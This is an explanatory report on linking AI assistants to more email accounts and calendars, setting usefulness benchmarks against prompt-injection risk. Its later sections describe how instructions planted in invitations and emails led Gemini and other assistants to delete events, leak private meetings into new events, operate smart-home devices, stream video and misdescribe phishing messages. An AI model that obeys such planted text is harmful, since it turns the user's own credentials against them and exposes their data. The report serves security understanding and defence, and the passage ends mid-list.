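# Giving AI assistants access to more accounts and calendars: usefulness against attack surface

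## Assistants, connected accounts and secondary calendars

AI assistants are products that use a language model to read a user's data and act for the user through tools. Well-known examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. A user can link any of them to a mailbox and a calendar, then ask what is scheduled this week or whether the plumber has replied. During 2026, Gemini began to search calendars beyond the user's main one, and ChatGPT began to accept several email and calendar accounts in the same conversation.

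Connecting more accounts and calendars makes an assistant more useful, because few people keep all their commitments in one place. It also exposes the assistant to more text written by other people, which a language model may follow as if the user had written it.

### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a user types "Am I free on Saturday?" to an assistant linked to Google Calendar. The assistant's language model only takes in and produces text, so the software around it has to fetch the calendar events. That software first gives the model one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, today's date and a list of tools with descriptions. One of the tools might return every event between two given times.

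The model then produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the inputs would be the start and end of Saturday 5 December. Ordinary software reads the call and, in some products, shows the user a request for approval. It then sends the query to Google's servers with a credential the user granted when linking the calendar.

Google Calendar returns the matching events as text. Each has a title, a start and end time, and often a location, a description, the organizer's address and a guest list. The software adds this text to the model's input, below the user's question. The model may then make another call or write the answer, for example that the user has a dentist's appointment at ten and nothing after that. Claude also works this way, and Anthropic says that Claude's answers cite the calendar events they draw on, with links to the originals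 where possible.

When an assistant has access to several accounts, its tool calls also need a way to identify the right one. Fp Switchboard's *Multi-Account Access*, the documentation for a small tool that links several Google accounts to an assistant, describes one solution. A search covers every account by default, and each result comes back with a label such as "work" or "personal". To send an email, the model has to name the account in the tool call, or the call fails with an error.

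When a user asks whether Saturday is free, the assistant can only use the events that the calendar tool returns. If a daughter's swimming meet is on a family calendar that the tool didn't search, the assistant will report a free afternoon, and its reply won't show that a calendar was missed. Other people may also have written some of the events that the tool does return. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can choose its title and description, and the model receives that text in the same input as the user's question.

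Prompt injection exploits this. An outsider writes text that the assistant reads as data but the model follows as an instruction. Today's language models have no separate, protected input for commands. They receive the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched event as one sequence of text, and have only their training and any labels the developer adds to tell them apart. An attacker might therefore send an invitation with a normal agenda and, below it, a line telling the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and forward it. When the user asks about Saturday, the assistant fetches that event with the others, and the model may act on the attacker's line as well as the user's question. The attacker doesn't need a password or a click on a link. Many attempts fail, but security researchers have steered Gemini using only calendar invitations.

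An instruction channel is any place where an outsider can write text that the assistant will later read, such as incoming email, invitations and shared calendars. The damage an injected instruction can do depends on which tools the model can use at that moment. Outward actions are tool calls whose result someone other than the user can see, such as sending an email or creating a shared event. They are often the most valuable to an attacker because they can carry private data out. The attack surface is every route by which an outsider can influence the assistant and cause harm through it. In computer security, the standard answer to a growing attack surface is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

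### Connectors, scopes, calendars and accounts

A connector is the link through which an assistant reaches an outside service. Anthropic and Microsoft use that term, while Google says "connected app". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* defines an app as the link to a service such as Google Drive, and a plugin as a package that can hold one or more apps along with reusable instructions.

A connector can normally access whatever its user can access. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* explains that Claude inherits each person's permissions from the service, so it can't open a file that the user can't open. But when a colleague shares something new with the user, the connector may gain access to it too, even though the user has changed nothing in the assistant.

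When a user links an account, the provider shows a consent screen listing scopes, which are named permissions that set what an app may read or change in that account. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reports that ChatGPT asks for write access as well as read access to Gmail and Google Calendar. Google's ordinary calendar scopes cover all the calendars in an account, so the permission also covers calendars that others share with the user later.

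That makes the difference between another calendar and another account larger than it sounds.

Every Google account has a primary calendar under the user's email address. All other calendars are secondary, whether the user created them, for example for a sports club or a project, or somebody else shared them. According to Google's *Automatic addition of owned secondary calendars to your calendar list* (2026), an owner controls a secondary calendar's settings and sharing permissions and can delete it for all its subscribers. Google recommends owning no more than 100, which suggests that some people have many. Several people may be able to write entries on a shared calendar, and the user may have no control over who they are.

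A secondary account, such as a work account beside a personal one, has its own sign-in, mailbox, contacts and calendars. To link it, the user goes through the consent screen again and grants a second set of scopes. For supported apps, an employer on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan can have OpenAI block staff from linking work accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace, and Anthropic offers Enterprise customers a similar restriction.

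Users can share a calendar from a second account with the account their assistant uses, where it becomes a secondary calendar. Android Authority's *No one noticed that Google has fixed Gemini's stupidest calendar limitation* (2026) describes how its author, who has personal, work and family Google accounts, shared the family calendar with the personal account. Gemini then included family events in its answers. The author chose not to share the work calendar, so Gemini did not include it. Sharing a calendar gives the assistant less access than linking the second account, because the mailbox is not shared.

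### How access widened

Google Assistant, the voice assistant that Gemini is replacing, could already read several calendars from several Google accounts, and Android Authority's writer had relied on it to do so. For nearly its first two years, the Gemini app could access only the primary calendar of one account.

In January 2026, Gemini gained access to users' secondary and shared Google calendars. Google did little to publicize the change, and Android Authority could not determine the exact day, only that two new sentences had appeared on a help page that month. Li reported in *Gemini app can now access your shared, secondary Google Calendars* that Gemini now searches these calendars by default when a user asks about their schedule. It can also create events on them, and move or delete events where the user has edit access, with some limits on what it can edit.

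"By default" deserves attention. A user who had linked Google Calendar when Gemini could read one calendar now had an assistant that read all of them. Android Authority's author also tried ticking and unticking individual calendars in the old Google Assistant settings, and found that it made no difference to the events that Gemini reported. (One setting there does carry over, the choice of default calendar for new events.)

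ChatGPT widened along the other line, by accounts. Before late August, as Mendes, in *ChatGPT and Codex now support multiple Gmail and Google Calendar accounts*, explained, each plugin could hold a single Google account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record three steps after that:

- On 28 August 2026, users on supported Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could link several accounts each for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts, and use them in one conversation.
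- On 17 September, OpenAI extended this to plugins beyond those three and offered it on all ChatGPT plans, including the free one.
- On 27 October, it added plugins for iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar, again on all plans. ChatGPT can search the mail, check the schedule and update calendar events.

The feature went from paid plans to everyone in under three weeks, though support still varies by app. Instead of the usual consent screen, the two iCloud plugins use an app-specific password, which Apple issues for use in one outside program.

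When a conversation has access to several accounts, the assistant can pick the wrong one. For that case, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the linked accounts and, where the app supports it, name the intended account in the request. This is a reasonable fix, but it relies on the user noticing the mix-up.

On 25 August, three days before the first of these steps, a less conspicuous change let Plus and Pro users set ChatGPT to run a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives. These tasks start when an email comes in, possibly from a stranger, rather than when the user asks a question, as in the Saturday example. OpenAI does pause a task when it reaches an action that needs approval.

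According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 7 July 2026, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector, which could previously only search and read, can draft and send email and manage calendar events once an organization's administrators enable these actions.

### Who still works with one account

As of December 2026, Gemini works with only one Google account at a time. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* tells users to sign in with the same account they use for Google Workspace, the company's bundle of Gmail, Calendar, Drive and related services. It mentions secondary and shared calendars but no second account. Singh (2026), in *I connected multiple Gmail accounts to ChatGPT*, confirmed on 5 December that Gemini searches only the active account's inbox, so a user has to switch accounts and repeat the question to search the others. Singh had moved to ChatGPT for this reason,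 and starts the workday with a briefing drawn from four Gmail inboxes and their calendars.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude can reach data only in the Google account the user has connected, including calendars that others have shared with that account. According to Varshisth (2026), in *How to Connect Multiple Gmail Accounts to Claude (in 2 minutes)*, linking a second Google account replaces the first. That guide comes from Composio, which benefits from the limit because its product gets around it, but the guide's account is consistent with Anthropic's. The guide also mentions reports from a few users who already have official support for several accounts, though Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November don't announce this. A limited test seems the most likely explanation, and most Claude users should assume they can connect only one Google account.

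Anthropic's documentation also conflicts on what Claude can do inside that account. The Workspace help page lists creating, updating and deleting calendar events, but the page for the Google Calendar connector describes it as read-only. Classmethod's *I tried retrieving schedule items with Google Calendar connector in Claude Code*, a developer's write-up, also reports that the connector can create, update and delete events. The read-only description is probably out of date, but users should not have to guess what Claude could do to their calendars.

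Microsoft's consumer Copilot can connect to only one personal Outlook account and probably only one Google account. When Microsoft (2025) added connectors for Outlook, Gmail and Google Calendar to Copilot on Windows, it promised search across "multiple accounts", which in practice means a Microsoft account and a Google one. According to Microsoft's help page as of May 2026, anyone who signs in with a personal Microsoft account must use that same account for Outlook. Users select a Google account during setup, and the page gives no steps for adding another.

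Like ChatGPT, Manus, an AI agent for office work, accepts several Gmail and Google Calendar accounts. One suggested use is to check a work and a personal calendar together before drafting a reply from the work address. The assistant then reads from both accounts and prepares a message to someone outside them. This is useful for a busy person, but it also means that an invitation sent to the personal calendar could influence an email from the work account.

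## What another account or calendar adds to usefulness

A simple measure of an assistant's usefulness is the share of a user's requests that it answers correctly and, if they call for action, completes. Another account or calendar can raise that share when it contains an answer the assistant can't find elsewhere. Android Authority's *Gemini's new features are useless as long as Google hasn't fixed this* gives the example of a work message sent by mistake to the user's personal address. When the user looks for it later, Gemini searches the work account and finds nothing.

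Another gain comes from combining two sources when neither gives the right answer alone. An hour is free only if every calendar is empty at that time, and a list of expected parcels is complete only if it covers every account the user orders from. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI gave an example of each gain when it let ChatGPT users connect several accounts: finding an email across several inboxes, and asking about the day across two calendars.

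When users could have got the same answer by switching accounts and asking again, connecting another account saves them effort. The measure above mostly misses this gain because the answers were already correct. It captures the gain only when switching is so tedious that people stop asking, or when they forget which account to look in.

Access to a source also doesn't guarantee that the assistant can finish a job there. Android Authority's *Gemini can now see every part of your busy schedule* reports that when Gemini gained access to secondary calendars, it still could not invite people or change the location of an existing event.

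### How often "free" is wrong

In a working week of 40 one-hour slots, a user's main calendar might be busy in 16 and a family calendar in 6. If 2 of those slots are busy on both, the family calendar shows 4 busy hours that look free on the main one.

An assistant that sees only the main calendar reports 40 − 16 = 24 free slots. Since 4 of those are actually busy, one in six of its "free" answers is wrong, but all of its "busy" answers are right. If the user asks about all 40 slots equally often, the assistant is right 90% of the time (36 out of 40). Adding the family calendar can raise that to 100%.

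Even ten percentage points can matter, because errors add up when a request involves several slots. Suppose the user wants to offer a client three possible times, and the assistant picks three at random from its 24. The chance that all three are really free is 20/24 × 19/23 × 18/22, or about 56%. In the other 44% of cases, the user offers at least one hour that is already busy.

The gain also depends on how much the calendars overlap. If the user already copies every family event to the main calendar, it already shows all 6 busy slots and the second calendar changes nothing. With no overlap, 6 of the 24 slots that look free on the main calendar, or one in four, would be busy.

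### Four inboxes in one briefing

Singh, the Android Authority writer who connected four Gmail accounts to ChatGPT, gives the most detailed description so far of using the feature. At the time of writing, Singh was following up with a furniture company from a personal account, handling story deadlines and PR pitches, and preparing client proposals for a separate business. Singh had found asking Gemini the same question once per account so inefficient that he or she went back to checking each inbox by hand, and sometimes missed an important email or forgot to reply.

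The morning briefing, which also draws on the task manager TickTick, takes ChatGPT a few seconds and suggests what to do that day and what to postpone. ChatGPT also puts tasks into the right calendar and drafts replies, which Singh edits and sends. Setup took some patience because Gmail, Calendar, Contacts and Drive each need their own connection, which could mean 16 sign-ins for four accounts.

Most of the benefit is saved effort, since Singh could already open all four inboxes, though the missed emails suggest some gain in coverage too. One user's report can show that the feature works in daily life and what a person with several jobs might use it for, but not how accurate the briefings are. Singh gives no counts and may never find out if ChatGPT leaves an important email out of a briefing. Singh also compares an AI briefing over four inboxes with checking by hand, so it's unclear how much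 of the benefit came from the extra accounts and how much from having a briefing at all.

### Tests on tasks that need several sources

No study appears to have directly measured how much more useful a second account makes an assistant. A fairly simple test would be to give an assistant the same requests with one account connected and then with both, and compare the results. The nearest evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way.

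*Claw-Anything* (2026) comes closest to measuring what another account adds. It simulated months of activity for invented users, including email, calendars and other services, and set 200 tasks that involve an average of about ten services each. Tasks that span several services were also run with the necessary tools hidden. Assistants solved 24% of these tasks with the tools and none without them. The zero was almost guaranteed, because the tasks were chosen to need several services. The 24% is more informative, because assistants had all the access they needed and still failed about three times in four. Most often, they found the relevant information but didn't turn it into the right action. Scores fell further as the number of services grew and when sources contradicted each other, as two calendars might if they list the same dinner at different times.

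*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how often real requests need more than one source. Its 184 tasks were adapted from requests that users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had discussed online, and 68% of the tasks involve more than one app. The share among all users' requests is likely lower, because people who discuss an assistant online probably ask for more complicated things than most users do.

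One study tested six models on a simulated computer with 17 apps, 2,398 emails and 679 calendar events, all belonging to one fictional office manager. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six, fully solved 66% of the tasks involving one app and 36% of those involving seven or more. Across all six models, one of the two most common reasons for failing a check was never opening an app the task required. Connecting a second calendar therefore doesn't ensure that the assistant will look at it.

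*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports a similar decline on 206 tasks involving mail, calendars, contacts and to-do lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 37.7% of the tasks that involve one of these areas, 34.0% of those with two, 16.7% with three and 14.3% with four. Of its tool calls, 99.7% ran without an error, so the failures came from what the model did with the tools. The comparison is rough because tasks that span more areas may be harder for other reasons, only seven tasks involve four areas, and each model had a single run.

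Newer models may have closed much of this gap, at least on simple tasks. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) reran a 2024 benchmark of 690 office tasks, some within one area and some across several. The test used a calendar of 300 events and an inbox of 500 emails, which is much smaller and tidier than real inboxes. GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in June 2026. Part of the rise came from corrections to the benchmark, which added about eight points to GPT-4's score, and newer models may have seen the published answers during training. These two factors probably don't explain the whole improvement.

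Several search tools in the benchmark return at most five results, and one of the remaining errors is that models sometimes treat those five as the full list. If one capped search covers several calendars, it will reach the limit sooner and leave out more events.

### When more access makes answers worse

Even an unneeded source can do harm, because every added source can give the model more tools to choose from, more text to read and more places to act by mistake.

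Extra tools cause the smallest of these problems. In *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-service, finance and travel tasks, then added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. They compared software that shows the model every tool from the start with software that lets the model look up tools as needed. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Irrelevant tools added | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
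|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, all tools listed | 75.3% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.4, all tools listed | 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, tools looked up | 85.1% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |

Even the weaker model lost almost nothing with 500 tools. A second Gmail account adds a few tools at most, and none if the assistant uses the same tools for both accounts and specifies which account to use. Someone who connects dozens of services might notice a loss, but would notice the delay first. GPT-5.4 took about three times as long per task with 1,500 listed tools.

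Looking up tools on demand can also make an assistant less useful, because the search can miss a tool it needs. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called MiniMax M3 on 150 tasks. The model solved 44% of them when given about eight suitable tools and 36% when given a list of all 1,168. It solved only 24% when a search step chose eight tools from that list, because the search often left out one the task needed.

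Extra text is a more serious concern, since another inbox adds more search results to the model's input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that longer inputs lowered accuracy even when models could repeat every relevant fact word for word. In some tests, the added input was only blank space. However, the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger models handle long inputs better.

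*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested four newer models on questions whose answers depend on short facts scattered through the text of books. Cutting the input to a quarter of its length by removing only irrelevant text raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43% correct, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed. When Arjmandi instead cut out the middle of the input, relevant or not, GPT-5.5 fell from 92% to 31%. Missing the right source therefore lowers a strong model's accuracy far more than reading an irrelevant one, which is a good argument for wider access.

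One weakness in that argument is that a page from a novel looks nothing like the facts in Arjmandi's questions, whereas the entries on two calendars look much alike. The effect of irrelevant text also depends on training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a 30–40% drop in factual scores when irrelevant documents came with the question. Training on examples with irrelevant documents cut the drop to 10%.

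An assistant with access to similar-looking accounts or calendars could also act in the wrong one. In the closest test so far, Kamiński and colleagues found that models used the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of 54,000 runs. The rate was still only around 1% when every irrelevant tool had the same name as one the task needed. But those servers belonged to different services, and nobody seems to have run the same test on two accounts of one service. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) reports that assistants operating a phone chose a similar but wrong item more often when the target was the user's personal content, even when the instruction named the target exactly.

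Some mistakes happen even when the model isn't confused. Gemini puts new events on a default calendar unless the user names another one. A writer at Android Authority changed that default to the family calendar, and now has to say "personal" to keep an event off it. Naming a calendar didn't work properly on the writer's Google Nest speakers. A user can easily move a dentist's appointment off the family calendar, but can't undo the harm if an agent posts private bank details to a work channel.

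An assistant that knows more about a user may bring up personal details when nobody asked. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots with and without a memory of earlier conversations. On questions unrelated to the user's life, GPT-4o mini without a memory scored almost 100 out of 100 for leaving personal details out. With each of four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 78. The memory systems retrieved details about the user even when none were relevant, and the models gave those details too much weight. These were older models, and a connected inbox differs from a memory because the assistant usually searches it only when a request calls for it. An assistant that searched every account before every answer would be more exposed to the problem.

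Connecting a source that the user seldom needs can lower the total number of correct answers, even if it does little harm per request. Suppose a user makes 1,000 requests, and 20 of them need an old account from a former hobby. Connecting the account lets the assistant get 90% of those right, a gain of 18 correct answers. If the extra material also makes 1% of the other 980 answers wrong, the user loses about 10, for a net gain of 8. If only 5 requests need the account, the gain is 4 or 5 answers and the loss is still about 10, so the user would be better off not connecting it.

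These figures are invented, and the 1% matters most. An assistant that opens the old account only when a question requires it could bring that figure close to zero, though it would sometimes fail to open the account when it should. For calendars, Gemini's default of searching all of them is probably right, because leaving one out can make a busy hour look free, while including an extra one usually adds only a few lines of text.

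## How calendar entries and emails become instructions

An inbox is an instruction channel because anyone who knows the address can write to it. The number of people who can read a source makes no difference, so this is true even though most people think of their inbox as private because nobody else reads it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Anyone who has the address | The user |
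| Main calendar | The user, and anyone whose invitation lands on it | The user, and people the user shares it with |
| Shared family calendar | Members with edit access | All members |
| Subscribed list of football fixtures | Its publisher | Every subscriber |
| The user's own running log, published on the web | The user | Anyone |

The running log is the only source that is not an instruction channel, even though it has the most readers. Readers matter later in an attack, because if an injected instruction makes the assistant write private details into a calendar, everyone who can read that calendar can see them.

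The sender of a calendar event can write text in several fields. Gemini reads event titles, descriptions, times and attendee details to answer questions about a schedule, according to TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026). An email has a subject line, a sender name, a body and perhaps attachments. Restricting an assistant to the short fields wouldn't solve the problem, because Nassi, Cohen and Yair steered Gemini through event titles and email subject lines in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025).

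### From an invitation to a tool call

An attack through an invitation follows the same steps as the earlier question about Saturday. The calendar tool returns the attacker's event with all the others, and the software adds it to the model's input. If the model treats the attacker's text as part of its task, it writes a tool call that follows that text. The software then sends the call with the user's own credential, and the service carries it out because the credential is valid.

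How often an assistant follows instructions placed in an email or calendar entry by a stranger depends on the model and the test. When it does, the call it makes looks the same to the receiving service as one the user prompted, and the service's logs will show a normal request from the user's own assistant. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one person and uses it on behalf of another.

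Splitting the assistant into parts doesn't necessarily help. Nassi and colleagues describe Gemini in early 2025 as having one central model that planned the work and called on separate agents for Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. Only the central model could start an agent, and each agent's working text was kept separate. But agents had to return their results to the central model, and the result of a question about this week's events was a list of event titles. Any title an attacker had written therefore reached the model that could start all the other agents.

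The harm can also come after the assistant has answered the question about the calendar, because the attacker's text stays in the conversation. In several of the researchers' demonstrations, Gemini acted only when the user sent the next message, a simple "thanks".

### Fourteen scenarios against Gemini

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025 and published them that August. They assumed an attacker with an ordinary laptop and the victim's email address, but no expertise in attacking AI models. They ran every experiment on their own accounts, and grouped 14 scenarios into five classes:

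- Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation. Gemini read abuse aloud to the user, or recommended an investment and supplied a link. A similar link could lead to a phishing page.
- Long-term memory poisoning puts the attacker's text among the facts that Gemini saves about the user, where it can influence later conversations. The scenario here is disinformation.
- Tool misuse turns the agent that fetched the text against the user. The Calendar agent deleted events and added false ones.
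- Automatic agent invocation starts a different agent. An invitation made Gemini open the windows, switch on the boiler or turn on the lights through Google Home.
- Automatic app invocation launches other apps on an Android phone. Gemini opened the browser to reveal the user's location, download a file, or send meeting titles and an email subject to an outside server. It also started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. The last scenario is a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts.

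The evidence is weaker for phishing, the worm and disinformation. The researchers present the first two as extensions of attacks they had carried out, and for disinformation they rely on an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

The attacks on the windows and the Zoom camera are the most instructive for someone deciding what to connect. The attacker got in through the calendar, which can't open a window itself, and then used whatever else Gemini could operate.

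To rate the scenarios, the researchers adapted a cybersecurity standard for cars, ISO/SAE 21434. Each scenario receives an impact rating from negligible to critical, set by its worst effect on the victim's finances, daily life, safety or privacy. Stolen emails count as critical, for example, and a deleted meeting as minor. Each also receives a likelihood score, which is the average of six factors marked from 0 to 3. Most of the scenarios score as follows:

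| Factor | What the attack needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | 3 |
| Expertise | The skills of a computing graduate | 2 |
| Opportunity | Possible at any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User's part | Something users do often, such as asking about meetings | 2 |

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". A grid then combines the likelihood and impact ratings. A very likely attack is a critical risk if its impact is critical and a medium risk if its impact is minor.

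Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high, very high or critical, but their text lists 10 of 14 at those levels, which is 71%. The difference is probably because they ran the Zoom attack both by invitation and by email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73%. Taking one point off any of the six factors would drop most scenarios to "likely", but all ten would still rate high or above.

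The score's label "very likely" is misleading, though, because the six factors describe how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts one.

The researchers then rescored the scenarios as if the assistant had five defenses they proposed, such as asking the user to confirm any action that draws on outside text. They judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, inside knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. That lowered the likelihood score to 7/6, or about 1.17, which counts as "unlikely", and no scenario rated above medium risk. However, they did not rerun the attacks, and the new score is close to the top of the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and make the theft of emails a high risk again.

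In a response printed with the researchers' findings, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video. Google still treated them as urgent. It improved its detection of suspicious links, added classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, and extended user confirmations to risky operations involving Workspace data, other apps or devices. Google also reran the original attacks with many variations and said the defenses held, but gave no figures. All users had the new protections before the findings became public.

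### Private meetings in a new event

In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed another way to attack Gemini through a calendar invitation. The Hacker News reported that the attacker put the instruction in an event's description and waited for the user to ask a question such as whether they had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini then summarized the user's meetings for a given day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. The user saw only a harmless reply, for example that the time slot was free.

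This attack needed only the calendar. The invitation delivered the instruction, and the new event exposed the data to anyone who could see it. Accounts differ on how often that included the attacker. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attacker could read the event, while Miggo, quoted in The Hacker News, limits this to "many enterprise calendar configurations". The narrower version is more plausible because colleagues can often see the details of each other's events, but a stranger usually can't see anything on a personal calendar. If nobody else could view a person's calendar, the attack would probably have created a strange event without leaking any data.

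Miggo sells security products and benefits when such flaws get attention, but Google confirmed and fixed this flaw, so there is little reason to doubt that it was real. Google's confirmation prompts from the previous year were meant to require approval for risky operations on Workspace data. They evidently had a gap, because by Miggo's account Gemini created the event without any action by the user.

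Android Authority published *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* on 21 January 2026, the same month Gemini gained access to secondary calendars. The timing seems to be a coincidence, because published accounts of the flaw don't tie it to secondary calendars, and an invitation to the user's main calendar would have been enough to exploit it.

### Who counts as a writer

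A shared family calendar is a narrow channel for giving instructions to an assistant that reads it. One possible attacker Nassi and colleagues name is a spouse who wants to know where the user is, but most families will reasonably accept that risk. Text from outside the family may be a more common problem. If a parent pastes a school newsletter into an event, or a teenager's assistant creates events from incoming email, a stranger's words end up on the calendar even though the stranger has no access to it.

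A subscribed public feed, such as a fixture list, is read-only for the user, but its publisher can change the text at any time. The user approves the subscription once and may never check the source again. If the publisher's web address expires and someone else buys it, the buyer can write to every subscriber's calendar. Nassi and colleagues warn of a similar risk in Google Maps listings and on YouTube, where an attacker could plant one piece of text to target anyone whose question leads the assistant to it.

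An attacker may also break into the account of a colleague the user trusts. While they have access, they can write wherever the colleague can, and a filter based on known senders will let the messages through. *Phishing attacks shift from people to AI* (Mashabane, 2026) describes a case of ordinary fraud that worked this way. An attacker used a customer's real mailbox to send a fake invoice for the balance of a transaction, and asked the supplier to refund the deposit. The company that lost money had not itself been breached.

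An attacker who takes over a colleague's account may also be able to use any assistant the colleague has. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes a demonstration in which the security firm Barracuda used Microsoft Copilot to turn one compromised employee account into a larger email fraud. The sender's address can also mislead when no colleague's account has been compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a message, analyzed by Barracuda, that looked like internal mail because its "From" and "To" fields named the same mailbox. Any source should therefore be judged by who can write to it, including anyone who has taken over an account, and not by whom the user meant to let in.

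Invitations can appear on a calendar before the user has agreed to anything. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings that control this, under "Add invitations to my calendar":

- "From everyone" adds every invitation sent directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known" adds invitations from the user's contacts, the user's organization and people the user has interacted with before.
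- "When I respond to the invitation in email" adds nothing until the user replies.

Only the last setting blocks invitations from a colleague's compromised account, and changing the setting affects only new invitations, so existing events stay on the calendar. Nassi and colleagues assumed that most people never change the default. Calendly, a scheduling company, says the default adds events only from people the user has interacted with. If so, a stranger's invitation wouldn't normally reach the calendar, but one from a former client or an ex-partner would.

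An assistant that reads both email and the calendar can receive an invitation through one even when it is blocked from the other. Even under the strictest setting, an invitation that Google keeps off the calendar still arrives in the inbox with the same title and description. *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026) quotes an engineer at the email security company Sublime Security, who warns that a filter may quarantine the email while the meeting still appears on the calendar.

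### Tasks that start when a message arrives

In all the attacks above, the planted text had no effect until the user asked a question. Nassi and colleagues called this a "half-click" attack because it requires the user to act, but only in a way that many people do several times a day. They also warned of attacks that need no click, against products that run a model automatically on incoming data, such as Apple Intelligence, which summarizes notifications as they arrive.

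ChatGPT's triggered tasks, available since August 2026, go further because they can use tools. A task can respond to new Gmail messages, messages in a Slack channel, or activity on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to shared code. On 29 September, OpenAI began letting other plugins start automations when something changes in a connected app. It also introduced "dots", always-on agents that keep working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own.

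When a task runs on every new email, the assistant reads more of what outsiders send. Suppose a user receives 60 emails a day and asks two questions about them, and each search returns ten messages. The assistant reads at most 20 emails, and sees a planted one only if it matches a search. With a task that runs on every new message, the assistant would read all 60. OpenAI gives the example of a task that summarizes an email announcing that registration has opened. To find that email, something has to check the others.

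The attacker can also choose the time. An email sent at three in the morning can start a task while users are asleep, before they can delete the message as junk. They aren't in a conversation with the assistant, where they might notice an odd reply. If the task pauses for approval, they have to judge a request they didn't make, perhaps hours later.

Nassi and colleagues give an attack 3 points instead of 2 for the user's part when it needs no action from the user. The extra point changes little for an undefended assistant, because the attacks already count as very likely, but it makes stealing emails or streaming video a high risk again for an assistant with all five proposed defenses.

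One advantage of a triggered task over an open conversation is that the user defines the job in advance. A task that only summarizes registration emails doesn't need to send messages or open a browser. If the product gives it no tools for doing so, a planted instruction can at worst spoil the summary. An always-on agent with a broad goal and several connected apps is much harder to limit in this way.

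### Attacks outside research

Criminals already use calendar invitations on a large scale, but mainly to deceive people. Zorz reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails in April 2026, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. Some led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. Sublime Security described a separate attack in which the link installed software that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. These campaigns don't depend on an AI assistant, but they show that attackers can easily put text on very many calendars, which is the first step of the attacks on Gemini.

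Instructions aimed at AI systems have also turned up, at first mostly on web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers two investigations, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. Google scanned an archive of the public web and found that malicious instructions had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Many of the other instructions it found were pranks. Forcepoint found a page with complete directions for making a PayPal payment, written for AI agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

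The clearest evidence for email came on 7 October 2026, when Barracuda described phishing messages that targeted both the reader and the reader's assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the person received a password-protected attachment, and hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. In another example, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. An employee who trusted the summary might then send money to the attacker. Both attacks work on an assistant that can only read and summarize, so removing its ability to send email wouldn't stop them. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

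Criminals also seem to expect a market for such attacks. Tarre (2026) reports in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that sellers on closed forums offer prompt injection tools by subscription, with AI assistants among the targets. Proofpoint, the email security company behind the research, calls the methods "still experimental".

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. The low figure is more credible because Darktrace sells protection against these attacks and would gain from a higher one. There appears to be no public record of a criminal using a calendar invitation to take control of someone's assistant.

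The true number of victims is probably higher, because a successful attack can be very hard to notice. In Miggo's attack, the user asked a routine question and got a normal answer, and the only visible trace was an extra calendar event.

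## How the attack surface grows with each added source

The case against connecting one more account or calendar has four steps:

1. A source that outsiders can write to is a new instruction channel.
2. Language models sometimes follow text that an outsider has planted in such a channel.
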